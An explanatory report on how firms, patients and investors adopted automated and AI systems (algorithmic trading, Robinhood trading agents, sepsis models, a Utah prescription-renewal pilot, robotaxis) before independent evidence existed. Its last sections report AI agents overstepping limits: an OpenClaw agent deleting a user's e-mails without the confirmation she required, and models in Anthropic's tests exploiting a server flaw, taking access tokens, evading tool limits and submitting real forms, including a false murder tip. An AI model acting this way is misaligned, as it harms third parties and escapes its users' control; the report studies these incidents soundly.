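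The claim that trading software is simple also supports Sotala's argument more than his opponent's. If a forgotten piece of ordinary code can ruin a firm, firms have been risking ruin without any advanced AI. Simplicity did help investigators trace the failure to particular changes in 2003, 2005 and 2012. They might not have managed this with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. ESMA warns that small adjustments to a trading model can add up to a major untested change, and it wants firms to be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions.

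The comparison with human error is partly fair. The Nordic crash began when a Citigroup trader in London, who meant to sell $58 million of shares, entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked more than half of it, and a trading program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. A person made the mistake, but software carried it out faster than any person could. In both this case and Knight's, the damage depended much more on whether something blocked the orders than on whether a person or a program made the original mistake.

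Speed also helps to explain why firms accept such risks. Suppose the firm in the worked example handled 100 tasks a minute instead of ten a week, and that once a year a fault made every answer wrong for 45 minutes. At $400 an error, the fault would cost $1.8 million. But at its ordinary error rate of 4%, the firm would make about $125,000 in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day and earn back the loss in 15 days. The system would be very profitable on average, but a firm with reserves of $200,000 would be bankrupt five minutes after the fault began. If the firm could recognise errors immediately and the system stopped after ten in a row, the fault would cost $4,000.

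### Whether trading firms adopted before they trusted

A trading firm can work out its profit or loss at the end of every day, so it soon learns whether a program usually makes money. In this respect, many programs had earned trust in a way that a corporate strategist, human or artificial, rarely can. SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. But this long record didn't cover a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it was almost no evidence of how likely a rare disaster was.

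Even narrow work can involve a great deal of money. The co-founder was willing to leave narrow work like splitting orders to machines, on the assumption that failures in it would cost little. But when Knight's router failed, the firm had to cover the losses itself, and they took nearly everything it had.

Knight's case is therefore strong evidence that executives will let software act when its failure could ruin them, but weaker evidence that they will do so knowingly. Knight's chief executive believed the controls met the rule, and the staff who reviewed them agreed. They trusted the controls without good grounds, rather than judging the risk correctly and accepting it. The fear that the co-founder observed in executives does little to protect them from dangers they don't know about.

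Knight's failure did not make the industry retreat from automated trading. ESMA now describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. Human traders who are too slow lose business every day, while disasters like Knight's are rare. The remedy was to improve the controls. Private investors now face a similar choice about whether to use AI agents, usually with much less money and no risk department.

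### Losses that reach other investors

Knight bore most of the measurable loss from its mistake, but its trades also disrupted the market. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes, and their prices moved by more than 10%. The SEC found that some investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise and others got better ones.

People outside Nasdaq bore more of the cost of a software fault at the exchange on 18 May 2012, when Facebook first sold shares to the public. New orders and cancellations kept arriving while Nasdaq's program calculated the opening price, and each time the program had to start again. Hundreds of hours of testing had missed this problem. Trading opened half an hour late, and some customers waited hours to learn whether they had bought anything. Kirilenko and Lo cite estimates that the fault cost traders $100 million.

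In the Flash Crash, the selling program followed its owner's instructions. A limit on the owner's losses might not have stopped the program, because the owner wanted to sell and could afford to. The sale was dangerous because of its effect on other traders, which the seller had little reason to consider and couldn't easily predict. A firm that has measured the risk to its own money can still expose other people to losses it hasn't counted.

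Regulation can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. A firm that adds a control that slows its orders may lose business to firms that don't, but no firm can gain an advantage by leaving the control out if all of them must add it. When the SEC consulted on the market access rule, most brokers and other respondents supported the SEC's aim, though several wanted changes to the details. Firms that already paid for controls had a good reason to want their competitors to do the same.

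These rules require firms to test their trading programs, but rely on limits and shut-offs to contain the failures that tests miss. Firms don't have to prove that a program will almost never fail. Regulators have so far kept this approach for AI too. ESMA notes that the AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so a trading firm can use an AI model without the conformity assessment that a program for ranking job applicants will need.

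## AI agents that trade for private investors

On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting AI agents trade for its customers. A customer could connect an agent she already used, such as Claude Code, tell it in plain English what she wanted, and leave it to buy and sell shares. To monitor the agent, she usually has only an app that notifies her after each trade, not a risk department.

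Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the firms besides Robinhood that let customers connect their own agents. In late September Robinhood built agents into its app, so customers no longer needed technical skill to use them. In the demonstration Roberts watched, the user named the agent and picked a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The user could then ask for anything from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to a "Loop", which can check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold.

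### How many customers use them

Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information. Robinhood (2026) reported nearly 100,000 customers with such accounts in its results of 29 July. By 29 September the number was over 150,000, according to Robinhood's (2026) announcement of its built-in agents. That is about 0.5% of its customers, but before the built-in agents were introduced, only people who could set up an agent themselves could take part.

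Most of them risked little money. The accounts held just over $100 million in July, or about $1,000 each. In October the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that the total had passed $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. That is about $1,700 an account, or less if the number of accounts had grown since September. Robinhood's managed-portfolio service had about $6,700 per customer in July, but it had been attracting deposits for longer.

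Tenev pointed out that the agents' accounts start empty, so customers have to choose to put money in. This makes the figures better evidence of deliberate adoption than counts of people whose phone or search engine came with AI. They are weaker evidence of trust, because someone who doubts an agent might still give it $1,000 to see what happens.

One widely repeated number exaggerates how much the agents trade. Roberts reports that they made nearly 30 million transactions a day in late September. TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes the same figure as tool queries, which would include an agent looking up a price. That is about 200 queries a day per account, most of which were probably not orders.

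### What customers agree to

In May, Robinhood (2026) published terms that require customers to "assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. It warns that agents can misinterpret instructions, act on outdated information and be hard to stop in real time. Despite these warnings, 150,000 private investors opened accounts, whereas the co-founder who argued with Sotala expected such warnings to keep executives away from AI.

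The same May launch included a credit card for agents, so Robinhood now offers three ways to let an agent use a customer's money.

| | Agent the customer connects | Agent built into the app | Agent with a credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it can spend** | Money in a separate trading account | Money in a separate trading account, with an optional limit on how much it trades at a time | Up to a limit the customer sets, on a separate virtual card |
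| **Approval of each order or purchase** | Not required, though the agent shows the customer some orders first | Optional | Optional |

The separate account is the most valuable of these protections. Unlike Knight Capital's limit, it can stop a trade. An agent with $1,000 in its account can't buy $3,000 of shares unless the broker lends it the rest. The customer can therefore limit her losses before she knows how well the agent trades.

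The limit on losses was simplest in May, when agents could trade only shares, which can't fall below zero. By July they could also trade options and cryptocurrencies. Someone who sells an option can lose far more than she received for it, so her losses are limited to her deposit only if the broker rejects orders the account couldn't cover. A customer who keeps refilling the account can also lose much more than her first deposit. The separate account limits what the agent can trade, but The Information reports that a connected agent can analyse the customer's holdings across all her Robinhood accounts, and that once this information reaches the AI company, Robinhood's security no longer protects it.

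Customers decide whether to delegate to an agent in stages. They can start with $50 and approve every order for six months, or deposit their savings and let the agent trade alone from the first day.

Roberts found it unclear who would be legally liable if a built-in agent made a mistake. Robinhood holds that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and that acting on its suggestions is like acting on something a customer learned from the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak because a friend who recommends a share doesn't usually place the order. It is even weaker for the built-in agents than for the May ones, because Robinhood now chooses which models to offer and runs them in its own app.

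Robinhood also has a reason to want agents to trade often. In the second quarter of 2026, $776 million of its $1.31 billion in revenue came from customers' transactions. TradingPedia quotes Morgan Stanley analyst Michael Cyprys, who expected Robinhood's growing platform to bring "more activity/customer and greater monetization of that activity". Robinhood earns money from an agent's trades and, if the terms hold up in court, pays for none of the agent's losses. Every unnecessary trade costs the customer money.

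### Whether agents can pick shares

An agent that only carries out orders has to follow instructions. If it also chooses the customer's shares, it has to beat an index fund, which would give her the market's return for almost nothing. So far there is fairly good evidence that agents follow instructions, but only weak evidence that they pick shares well.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models on managing simulated portfolios for 50 days. One portfolio contained 15 US shares and funds, and the other contained ten contracts from Polymarket, a site where people bet on questions such as whether there will be a recession. At each step, a model received its current holdings, live prices and news, then set the percentage of its money to put into each investment.

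Yu and colleagues found that models ranked high on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer, did not necessarily trade better. Some models did adapt their decisions to live news. An advantage of testing live is that models can't accidentally be shown information from the future. But the test covered only 50 days in one market, and nobody can rerun those days live with next year's models.

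In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Jackson Wang (2026) built a repeatable test that replays the rising market of 2026, the falling one of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent starts with $100,000 and can trade 56 large US companies after every fifth market close, holding at most ten at once. It sees only headlines that had appeared by then, and its orders go through at the next morning's prices, with realistic costs. Half of the design also hides names and dates, so that a model can't easily recognise a company whose history it has read.

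Wang then separated what each agent earned by choosing shares from what it earned by being in the market. The method fits the agent's daily return r to the equation

r − c = α + β₁M + β₂S + β₃G + β₄W + e,

where c is the return on cash and M is how much the market beat cash that day. S, G and W are the extra returns on small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The β numbers measure how strongly the agent's portfolio moved with each of these, and e is the day's unexplained remainder. What is left on average is α, or alpha, the part that could be due to skill.

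Wang ran six models a total of 91 times, and alpha was not statistically significant in any run. In the median run, the market and the three styles accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with buying or selling a random share from the same industry on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where chance would give the 50th. The agents favoured companies with good news, but Wang found almost no correlation between the news scores and returns over the next five days. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the agents.

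These results don't prove that the agents had no skill, because a year of share prices is a small sample. Two runs of the same model, with the same settings except for a random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Suppose the firm in the worked example lets an agent invest $10,000 of its $200,000 reserves, and the agent's skill is worth 2% a year. If luck typically moves the yearly result by 10 percentage points in either direction, the uncertainty in the average after T years is 10/√T points. The 2% advantage reaches twice that uncertainty, a common threshold for statistical significance, when

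T = (2 × 10 / 2)² = 100 years.

The firm needed about 700 tasks to tell an error rate of 4% from one of 6%, which was slow but possible. A private investor can easily afford to lose the $10,000, but will never learn from the results whether to trust the agent with more money. A high-frequency trading firm has less of this problem because it makes thousands of trades a day.

A private investor may also credit an agent with gains that came from a rising market. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 rose 12.1% between 2 January and 11 November 2026. A customer whose agent turned $1,000 into $1,100 in that time might well have been pleased, though the fund would have given her $1,121. Robinhood also sells research tools for its agents, which cost $5 to $30 a month after a free first month. A full year of payments for the cheapest would cost her $60, or 6% of her $1,000.

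### Misleading tests

Robinhood suggested in May that an active trader could have an agent test a strategy on past prices and then use it. Wang gives two reasons to be wary of such tests, even though they look like the kind of evidence some people want before they use an agent.

A test of a trading rule can mislead if it gets the timing of news wrong. Wang tested a rule that bought a company's shares for a day after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule seemed to earn 0.32% a trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the test had traded on news before it was published. With the correct times, the rule lost 0.07% a trade.

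A trading agent can also do well in a test on past prices because its model's training data covered that period. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time.

Wang's six models were small or medium-sized, and none was among the three in Robinhood's demonstration (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8). A stronger model may do better, but many competing traders will have it too, and a shared improvement may not help any of them beat the others.

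The agents were better at following rules. Wang told one based on GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash when markets looked uncertain or dangerous. In all six comparisons it held less in shares, by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and its portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 9.4 points smaller. Agents can therefore probably rebalance a customer's portfolio every month, but asking one to "look for opportunities" overnight is much closer to gambling.

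### What agents did with users' money

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of agents in two systems that their own laboratory built. In one, DX Terminal Pro, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts in February and March 2026. For 21 days, an agent in each account decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. The agents could trade 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends mostly on jokes and attention.

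Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit, and the median account returned about 49% of what its owner had put in. Users as a group still withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so some accounts must have done far better than the median. Fees could explain much of the loss. The system's designers deliberately set a high fee, 2.3% each time an agent swapped one coin for another. An agent that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would lose half of it to fees, even if prices never moved.

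The other system, DXAP, started in June 2026 and is closer to ordinary speculation. Its agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and let traders bet more money than they have. Most of the agents used practice money at live prices. Over four days in August, the agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for human traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents had made an overall profit, compared with 53% of the humans.

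The humans came from the exchange's leaderboard and may have been better than typical customers. But the simulation made the agents' results look better than they would have been in real trading, because their orders never moved the price and they didn't pay the regular charges for holding a position. Fees weren't the main problem this time, since the agents would have lost $148,000 between 8 June and 26 July even if trading had been free. The laboratory had good reason to want a better result, which makes the figures more believable.

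Barton and colleagues found that the agents' median position was five times the money behind it, whether the asset's price had been steady or volatile. At that ratio, a 20% fall in the price wipes out the stake. The exchange's rules forced positions to close when the stake was nearly gone. This happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. Positions closed this way made up 3.2% of all positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses.

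The laboratory told the agents to calculate how far the price could fall before a forced closure, but this didn't help. Agents that stated the number chose positions of the same size as the others, and more of their positions ended in forced closure (5.8%, against 1.2%), perhaps because they stated it mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade. The user's five-step risk control had more effect, with each step up raising the ratio of position to stake by an average of 0.425. A customer who wants a careful agent should therefore look for a limit in the software that accepts its orders rather than rely on an instruction to be careful.

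This will matter more as agents get access to riskier products. Robinhood said in May that it planned to let agents trade futures, and TradingPedia reports that the company's new perpetual futures allow traders to bet up to ten times their stake on Bitcoin.

### The wrong amount

In February 2026 a stranger asked Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency agent with its own wallet and an account on X, for a small sum. Instead of the small gift intended, the agent sent him about 5% of the total supply of its own token by mistake, nominally worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

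A person who had to approve the transfer would probably have stopped it, and so would a simple limit on its size. Approval is much less useful against a poor choice of shares. If an agent proposes to buy $200 of Ford, the customer can check that this is what she asked for, but she usually can't tell whether Ford is a good investment. Approval is still worth having for the errors it can catch. Someone whose agent places four orders a month spends a few seconds on each, and might avoid an order for $2,000 where she meant $200.

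Reviewing every action is a greater burden when an agent trades all night, because its owner has to stay awake or miss the trades. A limit on the size of each order gives most of the same protection, and a limit on the day's total reduces the harm if the agent makes the same mistake 50 times. Many Americans told YouGov they would insist on reviewing every action. They would have to give up overnight trading, even though a $200 limit might be enough to protect them.

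### Agents that trade alike

The Bank of England warned in 2025 that AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and behave alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. This had already happened without AI in August 2007. Roberts suggests that private investors' agents might also move in or out of an investment together, after conferring with one another.

DX Terminal Pro gives some idea of how AI agents could end up trading alike. On 1 March, 1,544 of its 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. Their portfolios also became more alike. For an average pair of accounts, the coins that both held rose from 30% to 47% of the coins that either held. All the agents ran on the same model and had only 12 coins to choose from, so they were bound to overlap more than shareholders would. Even so, 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying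 and others were selling.

Private investors' agents currently manage too little money to endanger the US stock market. If every agent had sold everything in a single day in October, sales would have totaled about $250 million. The program behind the Flash Crash sold 16 times as much, and Robinhood's customers traded about $15 billion of shares a day in the second quarter. Small companies are more exposed. Within an hour, 45% of the accounts bought the coin. If 45% of the agents' money went into one company that quickly, the total would be more than $110 million, enough to push many small companies' shares far above any sensible price.

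The sums could grow quickly. If all 29 million of Robinhood's customers gave an agent $1,700, agents would control about $49 billion. If those agents all followed Wang's rule about keeping 30% in cash, and all judged on the same morning that the market had become dangerous, they would try to sell almost $15 billion of shares. In Wang's test, the rule reduced losses for a single agent whose trades were too small to affect other investors. But selling by millions of agents at once could cause the fall in prices that each was trying to avoid.

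The market access rule wouldn't stop an agent from selling $500 of shares from its own account, because the order would be within its limits and wouldn't look like a mistake to a broker. Circuit breakers could pause the trading, but they wouldn't stop the agents from all making the same trades when it resumes.

Brokers can influence how alike the agents are. Robinhood is offering GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026 and charging for the other models, which gives customers a reason to choose the same one. The information shown to agents also affects their choices. DXAP showed its agents a short list that included the three fastest-rising assets. They chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was just off the list but otherwise similar. An exchange or broker might make agents less likely to make the same trades at the same time by showing them different lists or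 rotating the free model. But an individual customer has little reason to ask for this, because her loss is limited to roughly what she deposited, and the broker earns money when agents trade.

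## Medicine, driving and software agents

A Robinhood customer whose agent trades badly loses money she chose to risk. An AI system in a hospital or a car can do far greater harm to a patient or a pedestrian, who usually had no say in its adoption. Hospitals and carmakers therefore seem to have stronger reasons than private investors to wait for evidence. Yet in both medicine and driving, companies have sold some AI systems nationwide before any outsider had tested them, while other systems have needed official permission before they could operate on their own.

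### Sepsis alerts

Epic's sepsis model is the best-documented example of an AI system being used before there was evidence that it worked. Epic released it in 2018 to warn doctors of sepsis, a severe response to infection that can damage the organs. The model repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100, and the hospital decides how high the score must be to trigger an alert. Hospitals had good reasons to switch it on, because it offered help with their sepsis rates and came from a supplier many of them already had. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* notes that federal agencies judge hospitals on those rates, and that 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software.

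Hundreds of hospitals were using a model for predicting sepsis by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes for 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They didn't count alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

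Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. Fierce Healthcare reports that the model flagged 33% of these cases (its sensitivity). It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. Choosing the same number of patients at random would have caught nearly a fifth of the cases. The model did better than chance, but a patient with an alert was still less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

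The false alarms are acceptable if finding a case early saves a life, even though doctors had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The missed cases are more worrying, because a doctor who trusts the model may be reassured when it gives no alert.

Epic had reported much better results, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with the 0.63 the Michigan researchers found. AUC, a common measure of such models, is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

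Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model had learned to predict the cases that doctors already recognised. Hospitals want help with the cases their doctors would miss, but Epic's figures couldn't show how well the model found those.

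One hospital's results were also a poor guide to another's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model whose AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that dealt with some of these criticisms, and hospitals could adjust it to their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

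| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Patients flagged by the new version were 3 to 11 times as likely to develop sepsis as the average patient, depending on the health system. But the health systems' thresholds differ so much that if Michigan had used Emory's, the model would have caught far fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 30% of Michigan's cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

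By August 2025, before this study came out, 731 hospitals were using the new version to predict sepsis. Much like the first version, Epic's second model had therefore spread before anyone had independently tested it at several sites. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version four years after the Michigan study. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

Sepsis prediction also has a counterexample in Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in April 2024 after reviewing evidence of how well it worked. It was the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis to receive this authorisation, although Epic's model had reached hundreds of hospitals without it.

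### AI note-taking

Doctors were also quick to adopt ambient scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the medical note. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* describes them as one of the fastest-spreading AI tools in medicine. In October 2023 the Permanente Medical Group in California offered a scribe to 10,000 doctors and other staff, and more than 3,400 doctors used it within ten weeks.

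Results from randomised trials came about two years later. At the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. Doctors with a scribe used it in only about a third of their visits. One scribe reduced the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5% relative to those without a scribe, while the other made no significant difference. A trial of 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin found that a scribe made them less exhausted.

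Using scribes before these trials was a fairly reasonable risk. The doctor is in the room and can correct the note before signing it, and a hospital can cancel the contract if the scribe saves no time. The main danger is in billing. Insurers and regulators worry that scribes lead to larger bills because the notes list more diagnoses and describe the care as more complex. A doctor who checks a note for medical errors may not notice that it raises the bill, and the hospital has little reason to check, since insurers and patients pay the difference.

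### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah was much more careful with an AI system that renews prescriptions. In January 2026 the start-up Doctronic began a pilot there under a contract with the state. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The AI then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew only about 190 common medicines, none of them controlled drugs, and it can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

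The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must review each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI may send the prescription itself, and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

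Doctronic has described the terms differently. Its founders told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and then a 10% sample. If the categories are the nine classes listed in the contract, doctors would first review 2,250 renewals instead of 250 patients. In August the company told Fierce Healthcare, for *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that it would sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but the contract requires a review of all of them. The head of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed since the contract was signed.

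By the rule of three, no serious errors in 250 patients would rule out an error rate above 1.2%, and none in 1,250 would rule out a rate above 0.24%. But 250 patients spread over 190 medicines is little more than one patient per medicine. The first phase can therefore test whether the AI asks sensible questions and recognises complicated cases, but it can't show that it handles any particular drug safely.

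The monthly samples will be even less informative about rare errors. Suppose the AI wrongly renews one prescription in 1,000 and handles 10,000 a month. It makes about ten such errors. A 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of them and a 10% sample has a 65% chance, but the doctor still has to recognise the error.

### What Utah has learned

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor didn't approve a renewal, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. But no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

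The 91% is well below the 99.2% agreement with clinicians that Doctronic had advertised. The higher figure is from the company's own study of how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 500 urgent-care visits, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. Before the pilot, a buyer would have had no better number to rely on.

The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more. This would save doctors' time, but the first-phase record would then come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

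In April the Utah Medical Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the pilot only after it started. It argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment, because patients can otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. This answered the objection for the time being, but the pilot is meant to end that review.

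Caution has had some effect. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, came off the list over safety concerns. About three months after the launch, the state reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to trick the system. In August, seven months after the start, doctors were still authorising every renewal.

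The contract leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, and the company says its malpractice insurance covers the AI. Either side can end the agreement at any time. However, the state has promised not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, so a doctor named on thousands of renewals risks less than one who signs them herself.

Utah started other pilots before the first had finished. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports on the October announcement, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more companies' systems. One renews prescriptions, as Doctronic's does, another plans physical therapy, and the third prescribes certain acne medicines, which is a larger step than renewing what a doctor has already chosen. Clinicians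 again start by reviewing the AI's decisions before those decisions reach the patient. The new pilots also have outside evaluators, which is an improvement on the first pilot, whose published results came from the company's own doctors.

### Driver assistance and robotaxis

American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and they don't need approval for it. The regulator can order a recall if the model turns out to be dangerous. In October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road.

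The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, eight years after Autopilot's launch, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after examining 956 crashes. In at least 13 fatal ones, drivers had apparently misused the system in ways that Tesla could have foreseen. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall had solved the problem.

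These numbers show how slowly evidence accumulated, even though each crash was obvious at once. A driver who crashes while using Autopilot is officially at fault for not paying attention, so it takes many crashes before investigators look for a design fault. The numbers don't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous, because they don't include the distance that cars covered on Autopilot without crashing.

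Robotaxis have no driver to hold responsible for a crash. In California, a company needs one permit to test its cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to put them into service. A separate commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because the state believed the company had withheld information about the crash.

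Cruise had already passed the earlier permit stages, so the permit system didn't prevent the accident. But it let the state take the cars off the road after one serious injury, when there were hundreds of cars rather than millions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept its permits and expanded. In 2025 its researchers published a comparison with human drivers, based on 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

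This is impressive evidence, and far more than most AI systems have, but Waymo's own employees analyzed it. The analysis also depends on estimates of how many human crashes never reach the police, and it covers only cities that Waymo chose to enter, which have little snow. The distance driven is only about a fifth of the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated for comparing deaths. Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers, so California couldn't have asked for it beforehand. Instead, the state asked for enough evidence to justify the next stage and kept the power to reverse its decision.

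### An agent that lost its instructions

No regulator supervises what software agents do on people's own computers. The makers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, promise that it will clear users' inboxes, send e-mails and check them in for flights. Fortune (2026) calls it a darling of Silicon Valley, and it spread quickly in early 2026 although security researchers warned that such an agent could obey instructions that attackers hid in e-mails or web pages. An agent needs wide access to be useful, but wider access also lets it do more damage.

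Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was more careful than most users. Goldman (2026) reports that she first tried OpenClaw on a test inbox, where it worked for weeks. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it gained her trust on small tasks. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

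The real inbox was much larger than the test one. An AI model can hold only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a long job fills that space, the agent summarises what came before. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes this process, called context compaction. Yue's instruction to ask first was lost in the process. She had also removed all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive.

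Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of e-mails. Goldman writes that it deleted the whole inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but she had followed the usual advice to start small and extend the agent's authority as its record grew. Her test inbox was probably too small to fill the agent's memory, and if so, the problem could not have appeared there however long she tested. The firm in the worked example could make the same mistake. If it tests its system on 63 easy tasks, where the error rate is 1%, it has a 53% chance of seeing no errors. If it then gives the system only hard tasks, where the error rate is 16%, it loses an average of $47.20 on each.

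Her other safeguard was an instruction that the agent had to retain. Removing its permission to delete mail would have protected her messages even after the agent lost the instruction. Similarly, a cap on a trading agent's orders doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction to be careful.

### Tests on real websites

Anthropic tests its models before releasing them, which should suit people who want proof before use. But some of those tests gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the models' actions on websites unrelated to the tests. In some cases, they exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, they submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around a limit on one of their tools. Some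 of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes three incidents. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to finish its calculations there. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and queried the map's server directly. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

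The most troubling case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to perform example tasks on random web pages. One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming to remember somebody "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

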